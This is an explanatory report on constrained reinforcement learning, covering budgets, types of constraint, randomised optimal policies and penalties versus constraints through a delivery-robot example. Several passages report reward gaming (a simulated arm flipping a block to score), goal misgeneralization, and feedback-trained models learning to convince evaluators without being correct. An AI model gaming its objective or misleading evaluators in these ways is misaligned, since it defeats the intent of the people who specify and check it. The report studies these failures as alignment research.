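# How constrained reinforcement learning turns a stated objective into an agent's behaviour

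## Objective, constraint, policy and behaviour: the terms and a small example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designers also assign numbers called costs to outcomes they want to keep rare, such as collisions or overdoses. The algorithm then looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible while keeping the total cost below a set limit. Researchers have used this approach for robots, self-driving cars and financial decisions, and more recently for language models.

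Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning suits problems in which behaviour is easier to judge than to produce. For example, someone who couldn't write out the steering commands for a drive across town could still score the drive. But the training algorithm has only that score to work with, so the resulting behaviour may differ from what the designers intended.

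### The constrained decision problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The state contains everything about the situation that is relevant to what happens next. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), and the agent receives a reward r(s, a). The agent acts according to a policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. In most current systems, a neural network computes these probabilities, and training changes the network's parameters.

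Rewards arrive at different times, so the designers need a rule for adding them up. The common rule uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 of its face value, and an endless stream of rewards of 1 adds up to 10. The discounted total for one run is the return. Chance affects both the environment and the agent's choices, so the return varies between runs, and the quantity to maximise is its average, the expected return:

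J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an older model from control theory for which Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the classic reference, has one or more cost functions c(s, a) alongside the reward. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, add up each cost in the same way as the reward and set a budget d for the total:

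maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_c(π) is the expected discounted total cost. If there are several costs, each has its own budget, and a policy is feasible if it stays within every budget. Some authors write the constraint as a second reward that must reach a minimum, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

The budget applies to an average over runs, and discounting gives later harm less weight. At γ = 0.9, a collision at step 50 uses about half a percent as much of the budget as an immediate collision. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the cost its own discount factor, so designers can discount future reward heavily and still count a late collision at close to full weight.

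### Two routes and a budget of 0.2

Suppose that a delivery robot makes one choice at the start of each run. The fast route gives reward 10 and cost 1, because it crosses a corridor where people walk. The slow route gives reward 6 and cost 0. The designers set the budget at d = 0.2. There is only one decision, so discounting plays no part, and a single number describes the whole policy: the probability p of taking the fast route. Then

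expected reward = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

expected cost = p

Reward rises with p, so the best feasible policy has the highest p the budget allows. It takes the fast route with probability 0.2 and earns 6.8 on average. Always taking the fast route would earn 10 but use five times the budget, while always taking the slow route would earn 6 and use none of it.

The best policy therefore randomises between two actions. Without constraints, some deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state, does at least as well as any other. With a constraint, this is no longer guaranteed. The robot needs to randomise with only one constraint, although Kushwaha and colleagues connect this need with multiple constraints. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) shows that with M constraints, there is an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a policy without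 randomising. The robot has one constraint and uses two actions instead of one.

A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), gives a slightly more complex example. An agent starts either on the left or on the right. Crossing from left to right earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward, whose average may not fall below zero. Staying on the left earns nothing, and staying on the right earns 1 on both. If only the first step counts and three runs in four begin on the left, the best policy crosses from the left one time in three and earns 0.5 on average. The best deterministic policy within the limit never crosses and earns 0.25. The second reward earned in runs that begin on the right offsets the loss from crossing, so the best crossing probability goes up if fewer runs begin on the left. An optimal constrained policy therefore depends on where runs begin, whereas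 an unconstrained problem always has a policy that is best from every starting point.

The same post acknowledges that randomising is hard to defend in many applications. After an accident in the corridor, a company would have to explain that its robot had chosen what to do at random that morning. Requiring a deterministic policy lowers the robot's expected reward by 0.8. It also makes the search harder in larger problems, where even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case.

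### The occupancy measure

Both totals in a CMDP depend on the policy only through how often it leads the agent to each combination of state and action. The occupancy measure ν records this frequency, with early steps weighted more than late ones:

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries sum to 1, so that each entry is a share of discounted time. For the robot the entries are simply p for the fast route and 1 − p for the slow one. The expected return is the sum of ν(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected cost follows in the same way from c. (Kushwaha and colleagues leave out the division. Anyone who uses their version with this ν should multiply the budget by 1 − γ.)

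Reward and cost are both linear in ν. So are the conditions that make a set of frequencies achievable, which require the share of time in each state to equal the share that begins there plus the share that arrives from other states. A small CMDP with known transition probabilities is therefore a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. This means "the optimum of the stated objective" is well defined, even in systems too large for anyone to compute that optimum.

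Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected total reward and cost, even if one spreads its harmful steps over many runs and the other concentrates them in a few. Expected totals therefore don't capture this difference, and a designer who cares about it has to add information to the state or choose another form of constraint.

### Ideal, design and revealed specification

So far the designers have written down their numbers, but the numbers may not express what they want. The distinction between a system's "ideal" specification and its "revealed" one helps to separate what the designers want from what they wrote. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini drew this distinction in the first post on the safety research blog of DeepMind, the AI company. Vika (2018) announced the blog that September in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. In November, Alexander (2018) passed the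 terms on to a system safety mailing list in *AI and safety*, remarking that the problem is not peculiar to machine learning or even to software.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain three kinds of specification using a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description of exactly what the designer wants, which is for the mug to arrive in time and for nothing to break. The design specification is the proxy the designer builds into the system, perhaps a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is the behaviour people observe once the robot is at work. From here on, this report calls these the intended objective, the stated objective and the realised behaviour.

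In a CMDP the stated objective has several parts, and each can fail to match what the designer wants. The mug robot might have a reward for prompt delivery, a cost for each moment it is too close to another object, and a budget d for that cost. A robot that keeps well clear of everything and then slams the mug down on the table breaks the mug without exceeding the budget. Changing d would not fix this, because the cost function leaves out the damage the designer had in mind.

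Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended one. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Instead of picking up the red block and placing it on the blue one, which is fairly difficult, the agent flipped it upside down. This left its bottom face high and earned the reward. A fuller statement of the objective would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues note that it is easy to miss one of these conditions. They had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by then.

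The flipped block is a failure for someone who wants stacked blocks, but it is good news for someone testing a learning algorithm, since the algorithm found an easy way to score highly. The failure to stack the blocks came from a mistake in the reward, not from the learning algorithm.

### Where a gap can open

Wachi and colleagues divide the work into two steps, formulating the problem and optimising the policy. A finer division is more useful for tracing behaviour back to its cause, as the delivery robot example shows.

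The designers have to translate what they want into numbers. Perhaps they want nobody in the corridor to get hurt. They wrote a cost of 1 for each crossing, whether the corridor is crowded or empty, and a budget of 0.2, which someone had to pick. This step remains when designers use human feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. The stated objective in that experiment was the evaluators' approval, although the intended objective was correctness.

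The step from the formula to its optimum is mathematically correct, yet the result can surprise the people who wrote the formula. The optimal policy uses the whole allowance of 0.2 on ordinary days, because every crossing adds 4 to the reward, though the designer may have meant it for emergencies. The 0.2 is also an average over runs, of which four in five have a cost of 0 and one in five has a cost of 1. The flipped Lego block also shows up at this step, although its cause is in the formula.

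Then the training algorithm has to find the optimum, and it may not. If training stops at p = 0.35, the robot earns 7.4 but exceeds the cost limit. If it never learns to use the fast route, it earns only 6, less than the limit allows. Both policies depart from the stated objective, even if that objective is sound. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, warn that in a popular family of methods, which adjust the weight on the cost during training, the policy can swing back and forth across the limit while its average over training looks fine. The user gets a single policy, which may exceed the limit even if the average does not.

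The last step is from training to use. Suppose the robot has learned p = 0.2 exactly, and the corridor then becomes twice as busy, so that a crossing should now have a cost of 2. The same policy now has an expected cost of 0.4. An agent may also learn the wrong goal in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows that an agent can competently pursue an undesired goal in new situations even when the specification was correct.

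### Why the translation is an alignment question

Ray and colleagues define agent alignment as the problem of ensuring that an agent behaves as its user intends. By this definition, any gap between the user's intentions and the agent's behaviour is an alignment problem, whichever step causes it. They also report the criticism that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the alignment problem rather than solving it, because someone must still write the reward function, and usually the cost functions too, and an error in either can make the agent unsafe.

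They answer that constraints can work together with methods that learn objectives from human data, since a method that learns a reward can also learn a cost. They also conjecture that a learned prohibition will carry over between tasks better than a learned reward, because "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is assembling. The criticism seems right about the first step, where a budget is one more number that people can get wrong. It is weaker against the later steps, because an explicit budget at least gives people something to check the trained policy against, such as a limit on how often the robot may cross the corridor.

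Passing that check shows only that the agent does what its designers stated. They may still have stated something other than what they wanted, and either failure can hide the other. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a weaker algorithm may miss a loophole that a stronger one finds, and so end up closer to what the designers intended. If the robot's designers wanted no crossings but set the budget to 0.2 out of habit, a poor learner that never discovers the fast route gives them what they wanted, while a better learner with the same reward, cost and budget sends the robot through the corridor in one run out of five.

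## What different kinds of constraint allow an agent to do

The delivery robot crossed the corridor in one run out of five because its designers applied the budget of 0.2 to an average over runs. If they had applied the same number to the worst runs, or to every run, the robot would have crossed far less often or never. Write C for the total cost of one run, which for the robot is 1 on the fast route and 0 on the slow one. The best policies under four kinds of limit are then:

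| Limit on the robot's cost | Share of runs on the fast route | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all runs at most 0.2 | 20% | 6.80 |
| Cost above 0.5 in at most 5% of runs | 5% | 6.20 |
| Average over the worst 10% of runs at most 0.2 | 2% | 6.08 |
| At most 0.2 in every run | 0% | 6.00 |

### Limits on averages, on bad runs and on single steps

The standard CMDP limits the expected discounted total, J_c(π) ≤ d. Wachi and colleagues say this form is popular because it resembles the reward, so an algorithm can treat the two in the same way. Discounting gives late harm little weight. Even at γ = 0.99, a harm at step 200 counts for only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, of the same harm at the start.

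A long-run average drops the discounting. With cₜ as the cost at step t, the constraint is:

lim (1/T) × E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1} ] ≤ d, as T grows without end

A bound on long-run average cost suits tasks that go on without a reset. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, give the example of a wireless transmitter that should use little power while keeping the average delay within a bound. They warn that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the same bound on the average. A machine that does no harm for 200 steps and then incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a long-run average of 1, the worst possible, but at γ = 0.99 its discounted total is about 13 out of a possible 100. The long-run average, however, ignores any harm that eventually stops, so a machine that incurs a cost of 1 at each of its first 10,000 steps and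 none afterwards has an average of 0.

A chance constraint limits how often a run goes badly:

P(C > b) ≤ α

The chance constraint takes no account of how far a run exceeds the cost limit. If one crossing in ten ended in a collision with a cost of 50, the average crossing would cost 5.9. The expectation budget of 0.2 would then allow the fast route in only about 3% of runs, while the chance constraint in the table would still allow it in 5%.

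*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) describes a simulated Mars rover trained under a constraint of this kind. The rover had to cross a grid with rocks to reach a goal, and it sometimes moved in a random direction instead of the one it chose. The shorter paths passed more rocks. When the researchers lowered the permitted probability of a crash, the rover learned a safer path.

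Chance constraints are hard to optimise directly, so designers often limit the expected number of steps in unsafe states instead. Wachi and colleagues show that this is cautious because the probability of ever entering an unsafe state can't exceed the expected number of steps there. The probability may be much smaller. For example, an agent that enters unsafe states in one run out of ten and stays for five steps has a 0.1 probability of entering them and an expected count of 0.5 steps. A limit of 0.2 on the expected count would rule this agent out, although it would meet the same limit on the probability.

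Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost over the worst share of runs, so it takes in both how often runs go badly and how badly they go. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, write it as a minimum over a threshold ν. For the worst 10% of runs the constraint is:

min over ν of { ν + E[ max(C − ν, 0) ] / 0.1 } ≤ d

The minimum occurs at the value of ν that separates the worst tenth of runs from the rest. If the robot crosses in a fraction p of its runs, and p is below 0.1, the worst tenth contains every crossing and some harmless runs. Its mean cost is then p/0.1, or 10p, which reaches a limit of 0.2 when p = 0.02. If p is 0.1 or more, every run in the worst tenth is a crossing, so the mean cost is 1.

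*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses "CVaR" for a different constraint, a limit on the expected excess over a budget b, E[ max(C − b, 0) ] ≤ β. With b and β both at 0.2, each crossing exceeds the budget by 0.8, so the robot may cross in 25% of its runs instead of 2%.

An almost-sure constraint applies to every run, apart from a set of runs with probability zero:

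P(C ≤ d) = 1

Sootla and colleagues have aircraft landings in mind, where success with probability 0.99 may not be enough. Under this constraint, the robot never crosses and earns 6 at any d below 1, but always crosses and earns 10 at d = 1.

Per-step constraints apply at each moment:

P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t, or the weaker E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t

The limit dₜ can vary from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, argue for safety at every step because an expected total spreads the danger of one state over the whole trajectory. A car, for example, has to keep its distance at all times, since a collision takes only one step. A per-step limit alone would be a poor way to control harm that accumulates, such as a patient's total dose of radiation, because an agent that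 may incur 0.1 at each step can incur 100 over 1,000 steps.

Stricter limits usually reduce reward, and sometimes no policy can meet them. If chance can push the rover into a rock from anywhere on its map, no policy is safe with probability one. Lin and colleagues measure safety by how slowly the chance of staying safe shrinks. That chance falls roughly as Λⁿ over n steps, and their algorithm trains an emergency controller to make Λ as large as possible even when the controller that does the ordinary work makes the worst possible choices. With Λ = 0.999, the chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps is only about 37%.

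### Why the best policy often randomises

The robot's 20% came from simple arithmetic, but the same thing happens in any CMDP whose budget forces a compromise. The reason lies in the linear program over occupancy measures from Altman's book, which *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) restates for the discounted case. If μ(s′) is the probability that a run begins in state s′, the program is:

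maximise Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

Σ ν(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d

Σₐ ν(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) ν(s, a), for every state s′

ν(s, a) ≥ 0

The unmarked sums run over all states and actions. Dividing the solution's ν(s, a) by its total over all actions in state s gives the policy's probability of taking action a in that state.

Without the budget, the problem's conditions describe a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions, and each of its corners corresponds to a deterministic policy. A linear objective reaches its highest value at some corner, so an unconstrained problem has a deterministic optimum. The budget cuts through the polytope and creates new corners along the edges between old ones. If the best remaining point is a new corner, the best policy is a mixture of the two deterministic policies at the ends of that edge. For the robot, the polytope is a line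 from "always slow" to "always fast", and the budget cuts it a fifth of the way along.

The number of constraints also limits how many policies the mixture needs. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023) prove in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* that, under mild conditions, J constraints on undiscounted totals require a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic policies. For long-run averages, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens the bound by counting only constraints that bind at the optimum and don't duplicate one another, since a limit that the agent never reaches gives it no reason to randomise.

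An agent can carry out a mixture in two ways, and an expectation constraint doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose the robot makes five deliveries in a shift. It could draw lots once in the morning and use the same route all day, or draw again before every delivery. Both give an average of one crossing per shift. With a single draw, however, one shift in five has five crossings and the others have none, whereas separate draws spread the crossings more evenly. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* favours policies that randomise only a limited number of times in a run, and notes that a policy that draws again at each visit to a state may have to keep doing so indefinitely.

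An agent with a limit on expected harm also gains nothing by keeping track of the harm it has already done. As *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) explains, for any policy, even one that depends on its whole history, there is a policy that depends only on the current state and has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected reward and harm.

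Long-run averages need more care, because an agent may enter a region it can never leave. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) uses a similar linear program but assumes that every policy ends up in a single recurring group of states, so the averages don't depend on where the agent starts. Without that condition, there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and Yu and colleagues have to assume that one exists.

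### How an average budget moves harm between situations

An expectation budget covers all situations together, so the optimal policy spends it wherever harm earns the most reward. Suppose that half of the robot's deliveries are routine and half are urgent. The slow route earns 6 in both cases. The fast route adds 4 on a routine delivery and 10 on an urgent one, and each crossing still costs 1. If p and q are the probabilities of crossing on routine and urgent deliveries, then

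expected reward = 6 + 2p + 5q

expected cost = 0.5p + 0.5q ≤ 0.2

Each unit of cost adds 4 to the reward on routine deliveries and 10 on urgent ones, so the best policy uses the whole budget on urgent deliveries. It has p = 0 and q = 0.4 and earns a reward of 8. A robot that crossed in 20% of both kinds of delivery would earn 7.4 at the same average cost. The best policy stays within the budget only because its routine deliveries incur no cost. On urgent deliveries, its expected cost is 0.4, twice the limit that the designers set.

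This is fine if a crossing is equally bad whenever it happens and only the total matters. But if urgent deliveries go to one ward of a hospital, the people in that ward's corridor bear the entire risk, which the formula doesn't show. Designers who object can set a limit of 0.2 for each kind of delivery, which lowers expected reward by 0.6.

Sootla and colleagues found this kind of pooling in trained agents. They simulated a double pendulum, two linked rods that the agent must balance, and designed the costs so that better performance came with more danger. Two standard algorithms that limit the average cost, TRPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO), learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average cost stayed within the limit, but the cost varied widely between runs, and some runs resembled those of an algorithm with no constraint.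 The simulated physics was deterministic, so random events in the simulation can't explain the spread. Pooling can also occur across prompts when the agent is a language model.

An average budget restricts harm least in rare situations, because they add little to the average. If an emergency arises in one run out of a hundred, a robot that always crosses in an emergency uses only 0.01 of its average budget, however crowded the corridor is at the time. Changing this would require making crowded corridors count more heavily against the budget or setting a separate limit.

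### When the policy looks wrong from a later state

Someone who watches only urgent deliveries would conclude that the robot is breaking its limit. In *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), Haviv raised a more general form of this difficulty, which is that the only optimal policy of a constrained problem may violate Bellman's principle of optimality. Under that principle, a policy that is best from the start is also best from every state it can lead to. Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the principle to work out the value of a decision from the values of the states that may follow.

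*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through Haviv's example with numbers. The agent's expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%. Half of all runs randomly enter a region with no reward and no choices, where the agent spends 20% of its time in bad states. The other half reach a state with two options. Option a leads to a region that pays $10 per step. Option b leads to one that pays $20 per step, where the agent spends 10% of its time in bad states.

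An agent that began at the choice would take option b, since 10% is below the limit and the reward is double. But with option b, the average from the real start is half of 20% plus half of 10%, or 15%, which is over the limit, so the agent must take option a. It gives up half its reward because of a region it can no longer enter.

Chong and colleagues answer that the policy is still optimal at the choice, but for a tighter limit. The unlucky half of the runs uses up 10 of the 12.5 percentage points, leaving 2.5 for the other half, which may therefore spend 5% of its time in bad states. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) gives a related caution that whether a plan counts as consistent over time depends on the family of later problems it is compared with.

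This answer preserves the mathematics, but Chong and colleagues think Haviv would still be unsatisfied, and they add an example in which the limit becomes too loose. A person wants to be broke no more than 30% of the time. This person has a very small chance of winning the lottery, and can then save the money or squander it. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the optimal policy is to squander it, because winning is so unlikely that what the winner does has little effect on the average.

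Haviv preferred a sample-path constraint, which requires the long-run average of each run to stay within the limit with probability one. *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint* (1991) had already studied problems of this form. This constraint prevents the lottery winner from squandering the money, but it makes Haviv's own example impossible to solve, because half of the runs spend 20% of their time in bad states whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues therefore propose limiting only what a decision can influence. A limit on the two regions that the agent chooses between, but not on the region that chance selects, makes option b the best choice from both starting points. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) instead uses a measure of the risk still ahead to obtain a time-consistent policy, and tests this approach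 on Haviv's example.

Whether to limit the total or each region separately depends on what the designers want to protect. If the bad states release waste into one river, the total matters, and the agent should be more careful in one region after a bad start in another. If the bad states endanger different people in each region, a separate limit for each region is better.

This difficulty matters in practice for any system that replans as it goes. Suppose the software restores the full budget of 0.2 before each of the robot's five deliveries. Each plan stays within 0.2, but the expected cost of the whole shift is 1. Replanning is safe only if the software tracks how much of the budget the robot has already used.

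### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

Suppose the robot has the same five deliveries, each equally likely to be routine or urgent, and a limit of one crossing per shift. If the limit applies to the average over shifts, the robot crosses on 40% of urgent deliveries and earns 40 per shift, but about 26% of its shifts have two or more crossings. If the limit applies to every shift, and the robot sees only whether the current delivery is urgent, it can't cross at all and earns 30, because any policy that sometimes crosses could do so twice in one shift.

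If the robot can also see how many deliveries remain and whether it has used its crossing, the best policy saves the crossing for the first urgent delivery, or for the last delivery of the shift if no urgent one has come. This policy never crosses twice and earns a reward of about 39.8, only 0.2 less than under the average limit, but the robot needs the extra information to achieve this.

Sootla and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. They add a variable z to the state, which starts at the budget d and changes after each step:

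z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ

Without discounting, z is the budget minus the cost so far. With discounting, dividing by γ restates the remaining budget in terms of the next step's costs. Costs are never negative, so a run stays within its budget exactly when z never falls below zero. Wachi and colleagues use the same variable to turn a limit on the total cost into a limit on each step, so that no step may cost more than the remaining budget.

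Sootla and colleagues then replace the ordinary score with a large penalty n at every step where z is negative. What remains is an unconstrained problem with a larger state, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it, and its optimal policy has no need to randomise. If the penalty were infinite, any policy with a finite expected penalty would meet the limit with probability one. Jiang and colleagues add the cost so far instead of the remaining budget, for the same reason. Under a limit on every run, a policy that ignores its past may not be optimal or even feasible. Their example is an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery is empty. (Other researchers put the multiplier of a Lagrangian method into the state.)

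In a test where the agent had to swing a pendulum upright, Sootla and colleagues added the remaining budget to three standard algorithms. They trained each algorithm from five random seeds and tested each policy on 100 runs. Every run stayed within the budget, whereas some runs with the Lagrangian methods and CPO exceeded it. The researchers describe their policies as safe with probability one, but 500 runs without a violation can't show this, because they are also compatible with a violation in about one run out of 200.

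Another experiment removed z from the state and kept the penalty. On the double pendulum, the agent became too cautious and performed much worse, because its state no longer included how much of the budget was left. Removing z did little harm on the swinging pendulum, where the runs all started near the same position and so had similar budgets left at any given moment. A designer who tested only on that task might wrongly conclude that z was useless.

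The budget is the starting value of z, so a user can change it after training. Policies that Sootla and colleagues trained with a budget of 60 also worked at 40 and 80, though a few runs exceeded the limit. Training on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 improved compliance.

The method makes learning harder because each constraint adds a dimension to the state, and the agent has to learn what to do at many levels of the remaining budget. This may take more data than a Lagrangian method needs. The penalty also has to be the right size. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with excessive cost, but some runs had excessive cost again at 10,000 and 100,000, probably because of numerical problems in training. In a more complex robot simulation, a few runs still broke the limit, and a few others stayed safe but did much worse on the task.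 TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO did better on that task on average but regularly violated the limit. The method also does nothing to prevent violations while the agent is still learning.

Yu and colleagues adapted the idea to long-run averages. Their added variable records the total violation so far, and an earlier surplus can offset a later excess. The penalty for further violation rises with the excess and then levels off, which keeps the reward at each step within fixed bounds. With high probability, the total violation over T steps grows no faster than about √T, so the average violation shrinks towards zero. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on every run, because the agent may do harm in one period and make up for it in another. The method also requires a small, finite set of states and a lot of computation, since the number of operations grows as T to the power 2.5, a factor of 10¹⁵ for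 a million steps.

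## Constraints compared with penalties in the reward

Sootla and colleagues turned a limit into a penalty, but they first added the remaining budget to the agent's state. Many designers skip that step. They choose a weight w in advance, subtract w times the cost from the reward, and train the agent on the result with any standard algorithm. For the delivery robot, this fixed penalty gives

expected reward − w × expected cost = 6 + 4p − wp = 6 + (4 − w)p

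If w is below 4, the total rises with p, so the best policy always takes the fast route. If w is above 4, the best policy always takes the slow route. At exactly 4, every policy scores 6, so training may end with a policy that crosses in 20% of runs, in all of them, or in none.

The robot earns 4 extra units of reward per unit of cost, so raising the budget d by 0.01 would add 0.04 to the best achievable reward. In constrained optimisation, this rate is called the Lagrange multiplier. A designer who knew it exactly would know what penalty to put on each crossing, but would still need the budget to determine how many crossings to allow.

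### When the reward changes

Suppose the company raises the reward for the fast route from 10 to 14 and retrains the robot. The expected reward becomes 6 + 8p, but the expected cost is still p, so an agent with a budget of 0.2 still crosses in 20% of runs. Its expected reward rises from 6.8 to 7.6.

An agent with a fixed penalty of 4.1, by contrast, switches from never crossing to always crossing. Before the change, a crossing was worth 10 − 4.1 = 5.9, slightly less than the slow route's 6. Afterwards, it is worth 9.9. The agent's expected cost rises from 0 to 1, although nobody changed the penalty or decided that people in the corridor needed less protection.

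Whether this is a mistake depends on how the designers arrived at the penalty of 4.1. If each crossing does 4.1 worth of damage, measured in the same units as the reward, then crossing for an extra 8 is worthwhile, and the agent with the budget misses out on that gain in 80% of its runs. But if the designers chose 4.1 because it kept the old robot out of the corridor, the penalty is too small for the new reward. A penalty is therefore more suitable when designers know how much reward would offset the harm, and a budget is more suitable when they know how much harm is acceptable.

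### Penalties that do match a budget

The robot's penalised objective is a straight line in p, so the best policy jumps from one extreme to the other. With a curved objective, a penalty can make the constrained optimum the best policy. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves this for a language-model training problem whose objective is strictly concave, meaning it curves downwards everywhere and so has a single peak. For every tolerance within a certain range, some penalty gives the same unique best policy as the constraint.

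Many algorithms add this kind of curvature by paying the agent a bonus for varied behaviour, measured by the entropy −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). If the robot receives this bonus with a weight of 1, its best policy becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(w − 4))

With the original reward, a penalty of about 5.39 makes the agent cross in exactly 20% of runs, which matches the budget. After the fast route's reward rises to 14, the same penalty makes the agent cross in 93% of runs.

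Another possibility is to penalise only the excess over the budget. *CSPO* (2026) describes these methods, which maximise J(π) − ρ φ(J_c(π) − d), where φ is zero as long as the policy stays within its budget. If φ is smooth, such as the square of the excess, an exact match typically requires an infinitely large weight ρ. Some functions with a kink at the budget give an exact match at a finite weight, under further conditions. The shares of runs in which the robot crosses are:

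| Objective | Fast route pays 10 | Fast route pays 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 0.2 | 20% | 20% |
| Fixed penalty of 4.1 | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed penalty of 5.39 with entropy bonus | 20% | 93% |
| Penalty of 100 on the squared excess | 22% | 24% |
| Penalty of 100 on the excess | 20% | 20% |

The option in the last row is harder to use than it looks because the excess is a property of the average over runs. The training algorithm can't calculate the excess from a single crossing and subtract it from that run's reward, but has to estimate it from many runs. *CSPO* also warns that large weights can amplify noise in training and make the agent too cautious.

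### A problem that no weight can solve

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. They begin with a problem in which every fixed penalty fails. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 so as to

minimise cos(x) subject to sin(x) ≤ ε

As x grows, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the best choice is the largest x that the constraint allows, which is arcsin(ε). For ε = 0.2 this is about 0.201, with a cosine of 0.98. The penalised version minimises cos(x) + c sin(x), which is concave on the whole interval, so its minimum is always at one end. The minimum is at π/2 if c is below 1, and the sine there is 1, far above ε. If c is above 1, the minimum moves to 0, where the sine is 0 and the constraint holds easily. At c = 1 both ends are equally good and everything between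 them is worse. Setting c to the Lagrange multiplier, about 0.204, therefore gives π/2 rather than the constrained solution.

This is worse than the robot's case, where a weight of 4 made the right policy one of the best. The robot can randomise. If someone could choose x = π/2 with probability 0.2 and x = 0 otherwise, the average sine would be 0.2 and the average cosine 0.8, which is better than the 0.98 of the best single x. Mixing gives combinations of the two quantities that no single x can, and a CMDP always allows it.

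The problem returns if the designers require a deterministic policy. If the robot also has a third route with a reward of 6.5 and a cost of 0.2, and the budget is 0.2, the best deterministic policy takes that route. No fixed penalty weight makes this route the best choice, because it beats the slow route only for weights below 2.5 and the fast route only for weights above 4.375. The same could happen if the robot's neural network could not represent the right mixture.

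Ramirez and colleagues used a weight that adjusts automatically during training and recovered the correct x at every ε they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. They had to damp the adjustments because the simplest version of the method doesn't converge on this problem.

### The cost of finding a weight

Even if a suitable weight exists, designers still have to find it. A weight converts one unit into another, so it has no natural starting value, and its effect on the outcome is hard to predict. A budget is already in the units that people care about. *LACONIC* (2026), for example, limits the average number of tokens (pieces of text) in a language model's answers, and designers can derive that limit from the delay and computation they will accept.

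In one example, Ramirez and colleagues wanted a neural network with at least half of its parameters at zero. They started with one penalty weight that produced too few zeros and one that produced too many, then repeatedly tried a value in between. They needed seven complete training runs to get within one percentage point of the target, while a constrained method can do it in one.

They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, the six largest pushed it to 75% or more, and none hit 70%. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a self-adjusting weight, 15 worked. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate, against 74% for the penalised classifier closest to the target. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search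 between 1 and 2.15 might find a good weight. These are small supervised-learning problems, which are easier than reinforcement learning because the data don't depend on what the model does.

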